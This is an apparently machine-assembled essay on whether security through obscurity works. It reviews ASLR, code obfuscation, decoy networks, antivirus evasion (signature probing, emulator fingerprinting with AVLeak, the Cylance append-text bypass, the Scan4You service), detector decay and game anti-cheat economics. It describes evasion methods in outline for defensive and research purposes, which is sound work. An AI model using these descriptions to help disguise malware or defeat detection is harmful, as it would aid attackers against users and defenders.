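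Adding random bits helps far more than slowing the attacker's guesses, because each added bit doubles the search. The table shows the average search time at the guessing speed of the 2004 experiment.

| Random bits | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4,096 | 27 seconds |
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

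Shacham and colleagues calculated that a 32-bit system could randomize at most 20 bits while running, and concluded that the only benefit of ASLR on such systems was to slow the spread of worms a little. They thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit computers, which would have at least 40 bits available. But operating systems don't always use all the available bits. The 64-bit Linux systems that Hobson and colleagues described in 2014 randomized only 13 bits for the heap, fewer than the 16 that had failed ten years earlier.

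### One leaked address

Attackers do not have to guess an address if they can make the program reveal one. Shacham and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used a different kind of programming flaw to read an address from memory. PaX moved each region as a block, so a single address from a region revealed the position of everything else in it. Extra random bits make guessing harder but do not protect against such a leak.

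According to Hobson and colleagues, ASLR chooses a layout when a program starts, so an address leaked while the program is running stays useful until it restarts. A web server may run for months. Shacham and colleagues noted that frequent re-randomizing adds little protection against guessing but can limit the damage from leaks.

Sometimes attackers did not need a leak. In 2014, many Linux programs still loaded their main code at a fixed address because their developers had not turned on the option that allows it to move. On Windows, some widely used libraries also stayed at fixed addresses, and attackers concentrated on those.

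Implementation mistakes have weakened ASLR too. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems*, a 2016 Black Hat Asia conference paper, lists mistakes that cut the number of possible positions by 50%, 75% and 87.5%. It also describes a way to bypass full randomization on 64-bit Linux in less than a second, but still calls ASLR "very effective".

That judgment makes sense if we compare ASLR with no randomization. An attacker with a working buffer overflow now usually needs a second flaw that leaks an address. Attackers can share the method, but they have to leak the address again on each new target. If the leak is reliable, a program can collect the address automatically, so each additional victim may take little extra work. ASLR therefore gives the most protection when leaks are rare or when the attacker gets only a few attempts.

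### Why operating systems kept ASLR and little else

*Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, a 2016 analysis from Sandia National Laboratories, noted that more than ten years of research had produced only a few widely adopted moving-target defenses, most notably ASLR, which Windows, Linux, Android and Apple's operating systems all used by then. The analysts suspected that most others had not caught on because they hindered users and administrators as well as attackers.

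They illustrated this with a graph of the steps each party must complete. A user's program has to call a routine, store some data and return to where it left off. The attacker has to find a flaw, put something in memory and direct the program to the right address. Only the attacker needs to know an address in advance, because the system works out the correct ones for legitimate programs when it loads them. ASLR therefore makes one of the attacker's steps harder and reduces performance for users by less than 1%.

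Many other things a defender could move lack this property. For example, unexpectedly changing a computer's network address interrupts the connections of everyone using it. A defender can design around such problems, but then has to coordinate each change with all the software that depends on the old value.

The Sandia explanation is plausible, but the analysts tested it only on a defense they already knew had succeeded, and they estimated most of the costs themselves. Applying the same method to several abandoned defenses would have been a better test.

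They also stressed that ASLR works best alongside the rule that memory cannot be both writable and executable, and they considered neither defense particularly effective alone. Attackers can inject their own code if the rule is missing, and can easily find existing code to reuse if ASLR is. The rule involves no secret, so some of the protection that people credit to randomization doesn't depend on hiding anything from attackers.

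### Students attacking obfuscated programs

A program's owner can vary its memory layout from one computer to the next, but usually has to give every customer its logic. Obfuscation tries to make that logic hard to understand. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, 2013) tested how well this works by asking 74 students at four universities to attack two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client, each a little over 1,000 lines long.

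The students first had to find parts of the code, such as the one that counts laps. Then they had to change the program's behavior, for example so that a car never ran out of fuel or could take a shortcut across the middle of the track. The researchers tested the altered programs to check whether each attack worked. In the experiments comparing clear and obfuscated code, every student attacked one program in each form.

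The researchers tested two kinds of obfuscation. Identifier renaming replaces meaningful names, such as "fuel", with random ones. Opaque predicates are conditions whose outcome the obfuscator knows but a reader can't easily work out. One branch of each condition leads to the real code and the other to buggy decoy code. Adding them roughly tripled the length of the programs. The table shows the results for the tasks that required changing the code, with average times for successful attempts only.

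| Students | Obfuscation | Correct on clear code | Correct on obfuscated code | Minutes on clear code | Minutes on obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| 22 PhD | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 16 master's | Opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Renaming reduced the success rate in both groups and more than doubled the time the PhD students needed. Opaque predicates slowed students down but did not make them fail more often. Ceccato and colleagues concluded that renaming, the simpler technique, worked better, at least on these tasks.

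This comparison leaves out one advantage of opaque predicates. Reverse engineers usually start with a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code. The available tools for adding opaque predicates made decompilers fail, so the researchers wrote one that left them working. The experiment therefore measured how much the extra branches confuse a reader, but not any delay from having to repair or replace the decompiler.

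*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding about renaming. In the study, 50 undergraduates read short functions in Python or JavaScript and predicted each function's output for a given input. Accuracy was 40.5% on the original code. Renaming lowered it by only 1.8 percentage points, scrambling the order of execution by 6.3, and both together by 9.4. Obfuscation also added about a minute to an average response time of 140 seconds.

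The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues used functions of fewer than 15 lines, removed most of the informative function names even from the clear versions, and had students trace the code with pencil and paper. Names matter more when someone has to search 1,000 lines for the part that controls the fuel. Scrambling the order of execution makes code harder to trace by hand, but the students in the earlier experiments could run the program and watch what it did. To estimate how long a technique will delay an attacker, a developer therefore has to consider what the attacker is trying to do.

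Obfuscators can also disguise a program's data. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016) tested one such technique, VarMerge, by having students attack two C programs. It cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth.

Heavier protections translate the program into instructions for an invented processor and include an interpreter to run them. *ShieldedCode* (2026) introduces one that uses AI to vary the translation. An automated tool that works through a program's possible paths finished analyzing 3% of the functions under the new protection, compared with 31% under VMProtect, an established product. The test used an existing tool, so it doesn't measure how long the protection would last once someone wrote a tool to break it.

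### AI systems as reverse engineers

Renaming permanently destroys the original names, but reverse engineers need only names that make sense. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three openly available AI models could supply such names for 51 recent Java projects.

The models were good at detecting which names an obfuscator had replaced. The best setup scored 91.6% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. They were much worse at recovering the exact original names, with a best overall rate of 16.4%. That rate understates how useful the models were, because sensible alternatives count as failures. In one example, a model recovered three of five names exactly and suggested "logger" for "log" and "getResource" for "getURL". Someone looking for a particular part of the code would be nearly as well off with these names as with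 the originals.

AI agents can also do whole reverse-engineering jobs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two compact programs that 48 people had already analyzed in an earlier study. There were seven things to work out about each program, such as how it encrypted its messages and how an intruder could get the administrator's secret file. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point out of seven of the best human group on both programs, and were far faster. The other six did so less consistently.

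These programs were small, and the strongest agents retrieved large amounts of code at once and rarely went back to it. To check how far this approach could scale, Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs. Even a model that can take in a million tokens, or fragments of text, would run out of room for between 1.9% and 39.1% of these programs, depending on their type.

Obfuscation that makes code much longer could therefore still hinder AI systems. *CREBench* (2026), a test of reverse engineering on 432 programs that use cryptography, left out professional obfuscation tools partly because their output often would not fit in a model's working memory. On the included programs, the best agent recovered the hidden answer 59% of the time. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) argues that agents are likely to fail on obfuscated commercial software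 because they rely on patterns seen in training.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that language models will fail completely against obfuscated code. It tested models on programs with up to six layers of obfuscation and scored how closely the simplified code matched the meaning of the original. With all six layers, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, scored 62.9%, while a model that specialists had trained to remove obfuscation scored 58.3%. These scores measure similarity, not the share of programs that came out correct. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, though, and current ones are much more capable.

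AI has probably removed much of the delay that came from renaming and from the work of reading small programs. Its effect on heavily protected commercial software is less clear, because most of these tests measured accuracy rather than the time needed to produce a working attack.

An agent's effect on later breaks may matter more than its effect on the first. A vendor who obfuscates each new release differently relies on attackers having to repeat a lot of tedious work. If an agent can do that work in an hour, the vendor has to release new versions much faster to stay ahead, and customers may not tolerate such frequent updates.

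### Decoys that attackers know about

A network owner can also mislead attackers by adding decoys, which look like ordinary computers but have no legitimate users. To test whether decoys depend on secrecy, the Tularosa study varied both whether a network had decoys and whether attackers received a warning about them.

The researchers recruited 139 professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them. Each spent a day trying to break into a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. Half also faced 50 decoys, which answered network scans much as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. The warning read, "There may be deception on the network."

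*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed results for 123 participants. The table gives averages per person. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows that would have worked on several of the real machines.

| Condition | Participants | Successful attacks reported | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines |
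|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes, and those who also received the warning made the least progress on both measures. On the network without decoys, the false warning seemed to reduce successes from 8.4 to 4.8, but the effect was not statistically significant.

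Withholding the warning about deception did change how participants wasted their time. Unwarned participants tended to blame themselves or their tools and try again. They received 3,015 failure messages from the EternalBlue exploit, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups, and twice as many of them tried to log in to a decoy. Warned participants looked for the deception. They touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, rather than 21, and aimed one popular attack tool at twice as many decoys.

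The decoys kept working because the warning did not identify which machines were fake. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the participants learned something about the design but not the key. Half of the machines were decoys, and about 52% of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy, which is what we would expect if participants couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot [decoy]," the participant wrote.

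This key is unusual in that an attacker can learn it one machine at a time and needs to find only one vulnerable real machine, so a large number of possible arrangements gives little protection. The decoys make up for this in two ways. A failed attack does not prove that a machine is fake, because attacks on real machines often fail too, and every probe of a decoy can alert the defender. All the participants who faced decoys set off an alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. Spafford hoped obscurity would give defenders this advantage, and it did here because attackers had to learn on the defender's network.

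The study is less conclusive than the table suggests. The counts of successful attacks come from participants' own messages, and 13% of participants sent none during the task. The EternalBlue alerts, which come from recorded network traffic, show an effect in the same direction. But the researchers compared many pairs of conditions and omitted results that were not statistically significant, so the published comparisons probably look more consistent than the full set. The decoys were also very simple, and more realistic ones might have worked even better, as the researchers expected.

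### The fastest attacker and everyone else

Experiments like these can show why a defense slows people down and how long it delays them when they first encounter it. Ceccato and colleagues wanted to measure the delay because a vendor who plans to replace obfuscated code before attackers finish attacking it has to know how long they will take.

The average time is the wrong measure if one attacker can share a crack with everyone else, which Ceccato and colleagues call "break once run everywhere". They therefore also looked at the fastest successful student for each task. Among the PhD students, renaming raised the fastest time for the shortcut in the racing game from one minute to ten, which is still too short for a vendor to replace the code. Renaming gave no protection against the unlimited-fuel attack, which took the fastest student no more than a minute with or without it.

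Real programs are much larger than student exercises, and professionals attack them differently. In *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017), Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues studied three reports by professional testers who had attacked protected industrial software. The testers tried to understand the code, chose and customized tools, and defeated or worked around protections. Someone who has customized a tool for one protected program has a head start on the next program with the same protection.

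A short experiment can hardly measure that head start. In the student experiments, people understood clear code more efficiently in the second session than in the first, but their efficiency on obfuscated code was almost the same in both. However, students who saw obfuscated code second had only practiced on clear code, so the result is weak evidence on whether people get better at attacking obfuscation.

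The Tularosa participants had even less chance to adapt. They worked alone for one day and were told not to discuss the task, although more than half said such a job normally takes a week or longer. They could not buy the decoy system and study it at home, or return a month later with a decoy detector that someone else had written.

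## Antivirus products: what long observation shows

Unlike the Tularosa participants, malware authors can study the defense on their own machines. Antivirus makers sell the same product to everyone, so attackers can get a copy of the rules that run on customers' computers.

Antivirus makers keep their detection rules secret so that malware authors won't know what to change, and malware authors disguise their programs so that the rules won't match. Only the makers' secrecy is an obscured defense, but the disguises show how quickly a fixed rule can fail when attackers can easily change their files. A tool called a packer compresses or encrypts a program so that the file looks new but does the same thing when it runs. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025 (Saul, Chia and colleagues, *Trident*, 2026). That is too many for people to have written each one separately,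 so most must be old programs repackaged, and defenders have to keep up with the changes.

### What attackers can learn from each kind of detection

The simplest kind of rule is a signature, a short sequence of bytes that an analyst has found in a malicious program but not in harmless ones. The product blocks any file that contains it. An attacker can find the signature by repeatedly changing part of a blocked file and scanning it again to see whether the product still blocks it.

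Packing defeats many signatures, so products also use emulation. They run a suspicious file briefly inside a simulated computer, where the program unpacks itself and may expose a known signature or start doing something harmful. Attackers can learn how the simulated computer differs from a real one and write malware that does nothing harmful when it detects those differences.

Machine-learned detectors have no list of signatures to steal. Developers train a model on many harmless and malicious files, and the model scores each new file using features such as its size, the text it contains and the system functions it uses. An attacker can look for harmless features that lower the score.

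In a cloud check, the installed product sends a file, or a description of it, to the maker's servers for a verdict. An attacker who tests a file this way still learns the verdict, but the detection rule stays on the servers and the maker can see the test.

Most products combine these methods. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that most detections still come from checking the file without running it.

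### Testing that the maker cannot see

Yang and colleagues measured how much someone can learn about an antivirus product from its verdicts alone. They scanned altered copies of known malware with 11 products and recorded only whether each product labeled the file malicious or harmless. Finding the bytes behind a verdict took an average of 67 scans and about two seconds per file. In 93% of cases, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes, in files of up to a megabyte.

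The researchers could check their method on ClamAV, an open-source scanner that publishes its signatures. Where they could locate the true signature in a file, the bytes their method had identified overlapped it 97% of the time.

They then trained a separate model to imitate each product. On average, the imitations gave the same result as the originals on 97.4% of files, and malware altered using the imitations escaped detection 84% of the time. An attacker with a good imitation can practice without the product, much as people attacking AI safety filters can practice on openly released ones.

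This knowledge went stale slowly in one study, even though antivirus makers update their products constantly. Yang and colleagues followed seven of the products for seven months, and agreement fell only from 97.5% to 95.9%. Agreement is a loose measure of what leaked, since any two competent detectors will give the same verdict on most files, but the critical parts of the files also stayed largely the same. This is probably because most updates add rules for new malware and leave the old rules in place. Frequent updates therefore do not re-randomize the products.

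The inner workings of antivirus emulators have been no better protected. In *AVLeak*, Blackthorne, Bulazel and colleagues (2016) considered antivirus products among the hardest software to reverse engineer, and emulators harder still, so they tested emulators from the outside instead of analyzing the code. Earlier researchers had done this by extracting one yes-or-no answer per scan. AVLeak could extract whole pieces of text, was at least ten times faster, and usually answered a question in a few seconds.

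The team tested four emulators, including one from Bitdefender that more than twenty other products used under license. They found hundreds of properties that distinguished the emulators from real computers, such as computer names that never changed and clocks that started at the same moment on every scan. They then wrote twenty test programs that used these properties, and no emulator identified any of the programs as malicious.

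Some malware authors already knew this. Blackthorne and colleagues found a file on a Thai school's website that contained over 1,300 fragments of code specific to AVG's emulator. Someone had first uploaded part of it to a public scanner in late 2012. They also explained why EvilBunny, a sophisticated malware platform, shut itself down if it was running under a particular file name. Other analysts had noticed the check but did not know that the name came from Bitdefender's emulator. Secrecy had kept this detail from the analysts longer than from the attackers, as Hobbs would have predicted.

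Blackthorne and colleagues suggested that makers randomize these details, which would turn part of a hidden design into something closer to a key. Kaspersky's emulator already chose a new file name and network address for every scan. But randomizing names doesn't hide deeper differences between an emulator and real Windows. Consumer products can't run a real copy of Windows because of copyright and speed, so they imitate parts of it, and attackers can find errors in the imitation.

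Hiding the details of one product also does little good if it resembles others that anyone can examine. *SandPrint* describes a classifier trained on the characteristics of public sandboxes, which are isolated computers for running suspicious files. The classifier could also recognize commercial security appliances, although the researchers had no prior knowledge of their internal workings.

Blackthorne and colleagues disconnected the test machine from the internet before running their tests. This stopped the antivirus products from downloading updates and from sending samples to their makers, who therefore had no chance to notice the hundreds of discoveries the researchers made about their products.

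### Selling privacy to malware authors

Malware authors who didn't want to maintain dozens of antivirus products could pay someone else to do it. From at least 2009 until 2016, Ruslans Bondars operated Scan4You, a website that checked customers' files against antivirus software and reported which products detected them. It used as many as 40 products, according to Paganini's *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* (2018).

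Public scanners such as VirusTotal give similar results, but they share the files with antivirus companies, which Scan4You promised not to do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* says the service had at least thousands of users at its height. One user tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from stores in the United States. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You into the toolkit so that users could test their files without visiting the website.

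These customers paid for secrecy, which suggests they expected to lose something if antivirus companies saw their tests. But Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and keep changing them until nothing detects them. An antivirus company that monitors those submissions may receive malware before its author has used it on anyone.

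Cloud checks give the maker a similar advantage. An attacker who disconnects the network can study everything that runs on the customer's machine, but can't test the rules on the server without revealing the attempt. Spafford hoped obscurity would provide this benefit. How much it helps depends on how many scans the attacker needs. At 67 scans each, the roughly 120,000 malware files in Yang and colleagues' collection would require about eight million scans per product. A maker could hardly overlook eight million altered copies of known malware. But an attacker disguising only one program might need just 67 scans, which would be easy to miss among the millions of new files a large company handles every day.

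### The Cylance bypass

Cylance, which BlackBerry had acquired, sold an antivirus product built around a neural network. On July 18, 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to defeat it. They had taken the product apart and found that its model strongly favored files associated with a certain video game. When they added text from the game to the end of a malicious file, the model usually classified the file as harmless, even though the text did not change what the malware did.

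Accounts of the success rate vary. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* puts it at over 83% of 384 malicious files, while TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as saying "close to 90%". Cylance's own tests found 50%. The company denied that this was a "universal bypass" and said the technique defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. Even at 50%, an attacker could try again with another malicious file, and adding text to a file takes almost no skill.

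Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing, but withheld some details to prevent abuse. Cylance had a fix within three days. It updated its cloud systems first, and installed copies then updated automatically. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, accepted that the repair should stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. But CERT expected that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because researchers had easily fooled neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence about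 whether files were different. It also thought that Skylight's method would probably reveal exploitable features in other companies' products. Cylance could replace the leaked secret in three days, but an attacker who knew the method could look for another.

A test published a year earlier, SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), seems to point the other way. SE Labs took a Cylance model from May 2015, cut off its cloud access and exposed it to serious threats that appeared between February 2016 and November 2017, including WannaCry. It concluded that customers who hadn't updated the product for two years and nine months would still have been safe from the types of attack in the test.

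The two results are compatible, because a detector can work for years against attackers who aren't thinking about it and still have a weakness that an adaptive attacker can exploit immediately. The people who wrote WannaCry wanted to infect as many computers as possible and had no special reason to study Cylance, while Skylight studied only Cylance. SE Labs chose which threats to test, so its result doesn't measure the share of all new malware that the old model would have caught.

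### How fast an unchanged detector decays

Researchers have measured how detectors perform on later malware by training a model on old files and testing it, without retraining, on newer ones. Many early studies mistakenly shuffled files from different years before dividing them into training and test sets, so a model could train on close relatives of the "future" malware it was supposed to recognize. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that this helped to explain published F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

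In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin, a well-known research detector, scored 0.85 when they mixed apps from all the years together. When they trained it on 2014 alone, it averaged 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016 and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. A deep-learning version did slightly better in the second year but no better overall.

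In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the period to 2025 with about a million apps. They trained four types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014. The type that did best at first missed 1.7% of the malware in held-out months from those two years. It missed 51% in 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025, although the rate varied greatly from year to year. False alarms fell from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%, so a user would have had no obvious sign that the detector was failing.

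Windows detectors seem to decay more slowly. A model that Kan and colleagues trained on three months of Windows files averaged 0.80 over the following 21 months. Saul and colleagues tested a frozen model on a year of Windows files from 2019 and 2020, and its score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, with most of the drop coming late. For the first nine months, the model missed less than 5% of malware from families it had trained on, but in the last two months it missed about 15%. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware changes more slowly because Windows itself does.

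Drebin's scores fell because new malware families appeared, Android changed, and malware authors altered their programs for reasons unrelated to Drebin, including to get past other products. Few of them can have been targeting Drebin, a research system with a published design, so these declines don't measure how fast attackers learn a detector's secrets. A detector that attackers knew nothing about would decay too, so keeping its rules secret would not be enough to keep it effective.

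### What retraining restores

Retraining on recent files recovers much of the loss. Labeling takes most of the effort, because someone has to determine which new files are malicious. Kan and colleagues compared several labeling budgets for Drebin.

| Share of new apps labeled each month | Apps labeled over four years | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
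| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Labeling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, recovered nearly half of what full retraining could when those apps were the ones the model was least certain about. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so this would take around half a day a month. Labeling every app would take 52 days each month. Even then, the score stayed below the 0.85 of the shuffled test.

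Developers can also save effort by retraining only when new files start to look different from old ones. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) found across 400 experiments that this was nearly as accurate as retraining on a schedule and required far fewer retrainings. However, their models sorted malware into families rather than telling malware apart from harmless software.

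Another approach is to detect what attackers find harder to change. Saul and colleagues gave a large language model reports of what malicious programs had done inside a sandbox, such as which files they created, and had it write detection rules. They discarded any rule that flagged a harmless program in the training data. With the language model deciding uncertain cases, the remaining rules performed fairly steadily for a year without retraining. A system that combined them with the frozen Windows model scored 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year. This protection doesn't depend on hiding the rules, because although a packer can quickly change every byte of a file, a program that steals passwords still has to access them.

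The detection rules do depend on malware misbehaving in the sandbox. They mostly failed on programs that had done very little there, either because the programs crashed or, apparently, because they had detected the sandbox. The properties that AVLeak and *SandPrint* extracted are therefore useful to attackers even when the rules are sound.

The language model was several years newer than the files, so its training data might have included information about the later malware, which could help explain the year of steady performance. Saul and colleagues tested this with malware that first appeared in 2026, after the model's training data ended, and the rules caught 93.9% of it, about the same as before. But the files used to write these rules and the files used to test them came from the same few months, so the test shows that the model could write good rules for unfamiliar malware but doesn't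 show whether those rules would last a year.

Retraining a detector, or showing that it stays accurate over time, is little evidence of how it will fare against an attacker who targets it directly. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured accuracy over time and resistance to direct attack separately across three years. Automated attackers that could inspect the model succeeded 99.9% of the time against ordinary detectors. Hiding the model reduced this only to 93.9%. Against detectors trained on disguised malware, attackers succeeded only 0.1% of the time, even when they could inspect the model.

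Ordinary retraining helped the hardened detectors keep up with new malware, but undid part of this gain by raising the attackers' success rate to about 20%. Including freshly disguised malware in each retraining kept the success rate at 0.6%, and the detectors handled new malware almost as well as those trained without the disguised samples.

This is unusually direct evidence about obscurity because the same attacks were run against both hidden and visible models. Strengthening the model helped far more than hiding a weak one, which helped only slightly. However, the attackers learned their methods once and did not revise them as the detectors changed, so a person who kept adapting would probably do better than 0.6%.

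### What the records leave out

Observation is weakest on the attacks that matter most, because nobody can count undetected malware. This can also make studies mislabel apps. Kan and colleagues and Haque and colleagues both labeled an app harmless if no product on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. Malware disguised well enough to evade every product would be labeled harmless, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

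Correct labels also tend to arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out. An antivirus maker therefore can't measure a fall in its true detection rate in time to retrain.

The dates can be wrong too. *EXE-Bench* (2026) found that 45% of the files in a widely available Windows collection first reached VirusTotal after their supposed collection date. It used the timestamps inside the files instead, but malware authors can set those to any date. If a study puts files in the wrong order, its estimate of how fast detection decays will be wrong.

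Even an accurate record of decline may not reveal its cause. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared 15 versions of tools that look for malware in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. One stayed above 97% in every period. Another fell from 87% in 2021 to 39% in 2023, and a third from 77% in 2022 to 27% in 2024 and 2025. These declines are hard to attribute to attackers getting better at hiding, because the malware became simpler and used less obfuscation between 2022 and 2023, and the share that used any evasion technique was lower in 2024 and 2025 than before 2021.

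Commercial products are even harder to interpret, because their makers may change signatures, models, emulators and cloud rules in the same month. To isolate the effect of secrecy, someone would have to run two products that were identical except that one had published rules, and compare how quickly attackers got past each. Comparing ClamAV with its commercial rivals would be a poor substitute, because they also differ in staff and budget, and malware authors have less reason to evade a scanner that few of their victims use.

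## Game cheats: what prices and working time show

Cheats for online games are easier to count than the malware that antivirus products miss, because cheat makers advertise. Sellers list a price for each cheat on their websites, and many also report whether it is currently working. Anyone can therefore see roughly how much it costs to get past a game's defenses and how often those defenses block the cheats.

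Cheaters are also in a stronger position than malware authors, who have to get their code onto someone else's computer. A cheater owns the computer that holds the data the game maker is trying to guard, and can install the cheat on purpose and take the game apart at leisure.

### Guarding data on the cheater's own computer

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines competitive shooting games on Windows, where two kinds of cheat dominate. An ESP ("extra-sensory perception") cheat reads hidden information from the game's memory, such as opponents' locations, and draws it on the screen. An especially common version, the wallhack, shows opponents through walls. An aimbot aims the player's weapon. Older aimbots jumped straight to the target, but newer ones imitate human movement to avoid detection by other players and anti-cheat software.

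Game makers respond with anti-cheat, software that detects or blocks cheats. How much of the computer it can access depends on where it runs. Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where each has its own area of memory. The core of the operating system and its device drivers run in kernel mode, which has far fewer restrictions. Anti-cheat in user mode has no more power than a cheat in user mode, so most leading games now use kernel-mode anti-cheat. Valorant's anti-cheat, Vanguard, starts when the computer boots and runs all the time, which makes it harder for a cheat to load first and hide.

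Windows is supposed to admit code to the kernel only if it carries an approved digital signature, which anti-cheat makers can get and cheat makers can't. Cheat makers get around this by loading a genuine signed driver that has a known flaw and using the flaw to put their own code in the kernel.

### What cheats cost

Collins and colleagues found 80 sites selling cheats, mostly in Europe and North America, each with more than 5,000 visits a month. The sites sell subscriptions lasting from a day to three months, and many publish customer reviews. They can operate openly because cheating at games is not a crime in most countries, though South Korea and China are among the exceptions. The game company Bungie had sued several sellers for copyright infringement, but all of them were still in business.

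The researchers estimated each site's monthly revenue by multiplying its traffic by its average monthly price and by the share of visitors who buy something at ordinary online shops, 0.7% to 4%. Sky Cheats, for example, had about 197,000 visits a month and an average price of $92, so its estimated revenue was $128,000 to $730,000 a month. The estimate for all 80 sites together was $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, with 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month.

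The model may underestimate sales, at least for one seller. Payment records from Bungie's lawsuit against Veteran Cheats showed that the site had sold 5,848 cheats for Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the model's highest estimate was 3,699. Even at the bottom of the range, sellers can afford to pay people to repair cheats whenever a game changes.

### Strength, price and uptime

Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests on 11 popular shooters to compare their defenses. They wrote harmless programs that used the same techniques as cheats, such as injecting code into the game or loading a flawed driver, and recorded whether the anti-cheat blocked them, crashed the game or banned the player. They ranked the games by how much the anti-cheat stopped and how severely it punished offenders.

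The researchers took the prices of cheats for these games from 21 sites. They measured cheat uptime, the share of days on which a seller lists a cheat as working, with a program that checked the status pages of nine sites for 37 days. The table ranks the games from strongest to weakest anti-cheat. Counter-Strike 2 and Team Fortress 2 tied because they use the same anti-cheat.

| Game | Where its anti-cheat runs | Strength rank | Mean uptime | Median uptime | Cheats monitored |
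|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 1.1 | 50% | 52.9% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 1.2 | 69.8% | 85.3% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 2.1 | 87.7% | 100% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 2.2 | 83.3% | 88.6% | 16 |
| The Finals | Kernel | 2.3 | 83.4% | 94.1% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 2.4 | 73.8% | 100% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 2.5 | 77.2% | 97.1% | 25 |
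| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 2.6 | 72.4% | 100% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 3.1 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | User mode | 3.2 | 98.0% | 100% | 3 |

An anti-cheat that runs in the kernel can still be weak. Warzone's does, but it detected none of the kernel-level tests. Overwatch 2 ranked above two kernel-mode games, partly because it bans players for lighter offenses and requires a new phone number for each account.

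The strength of a game's anti-cheat had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of its cheats (1 would be perfect) and −0.765 with their uptime. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with price. Sellers offered cheats for every game. Collins and colleagues concluded that strong anti-cheat makes cheats more expensive and less reliable but does not eliminate them.

### How far the correlations go

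The researchers treated any correlation above 0.5 as significant. With only 11 games, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Both main results do, but the uptime correlation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.94 to −0.3. The games are also not fully independent, because they use only eight anti-cheat products between them.

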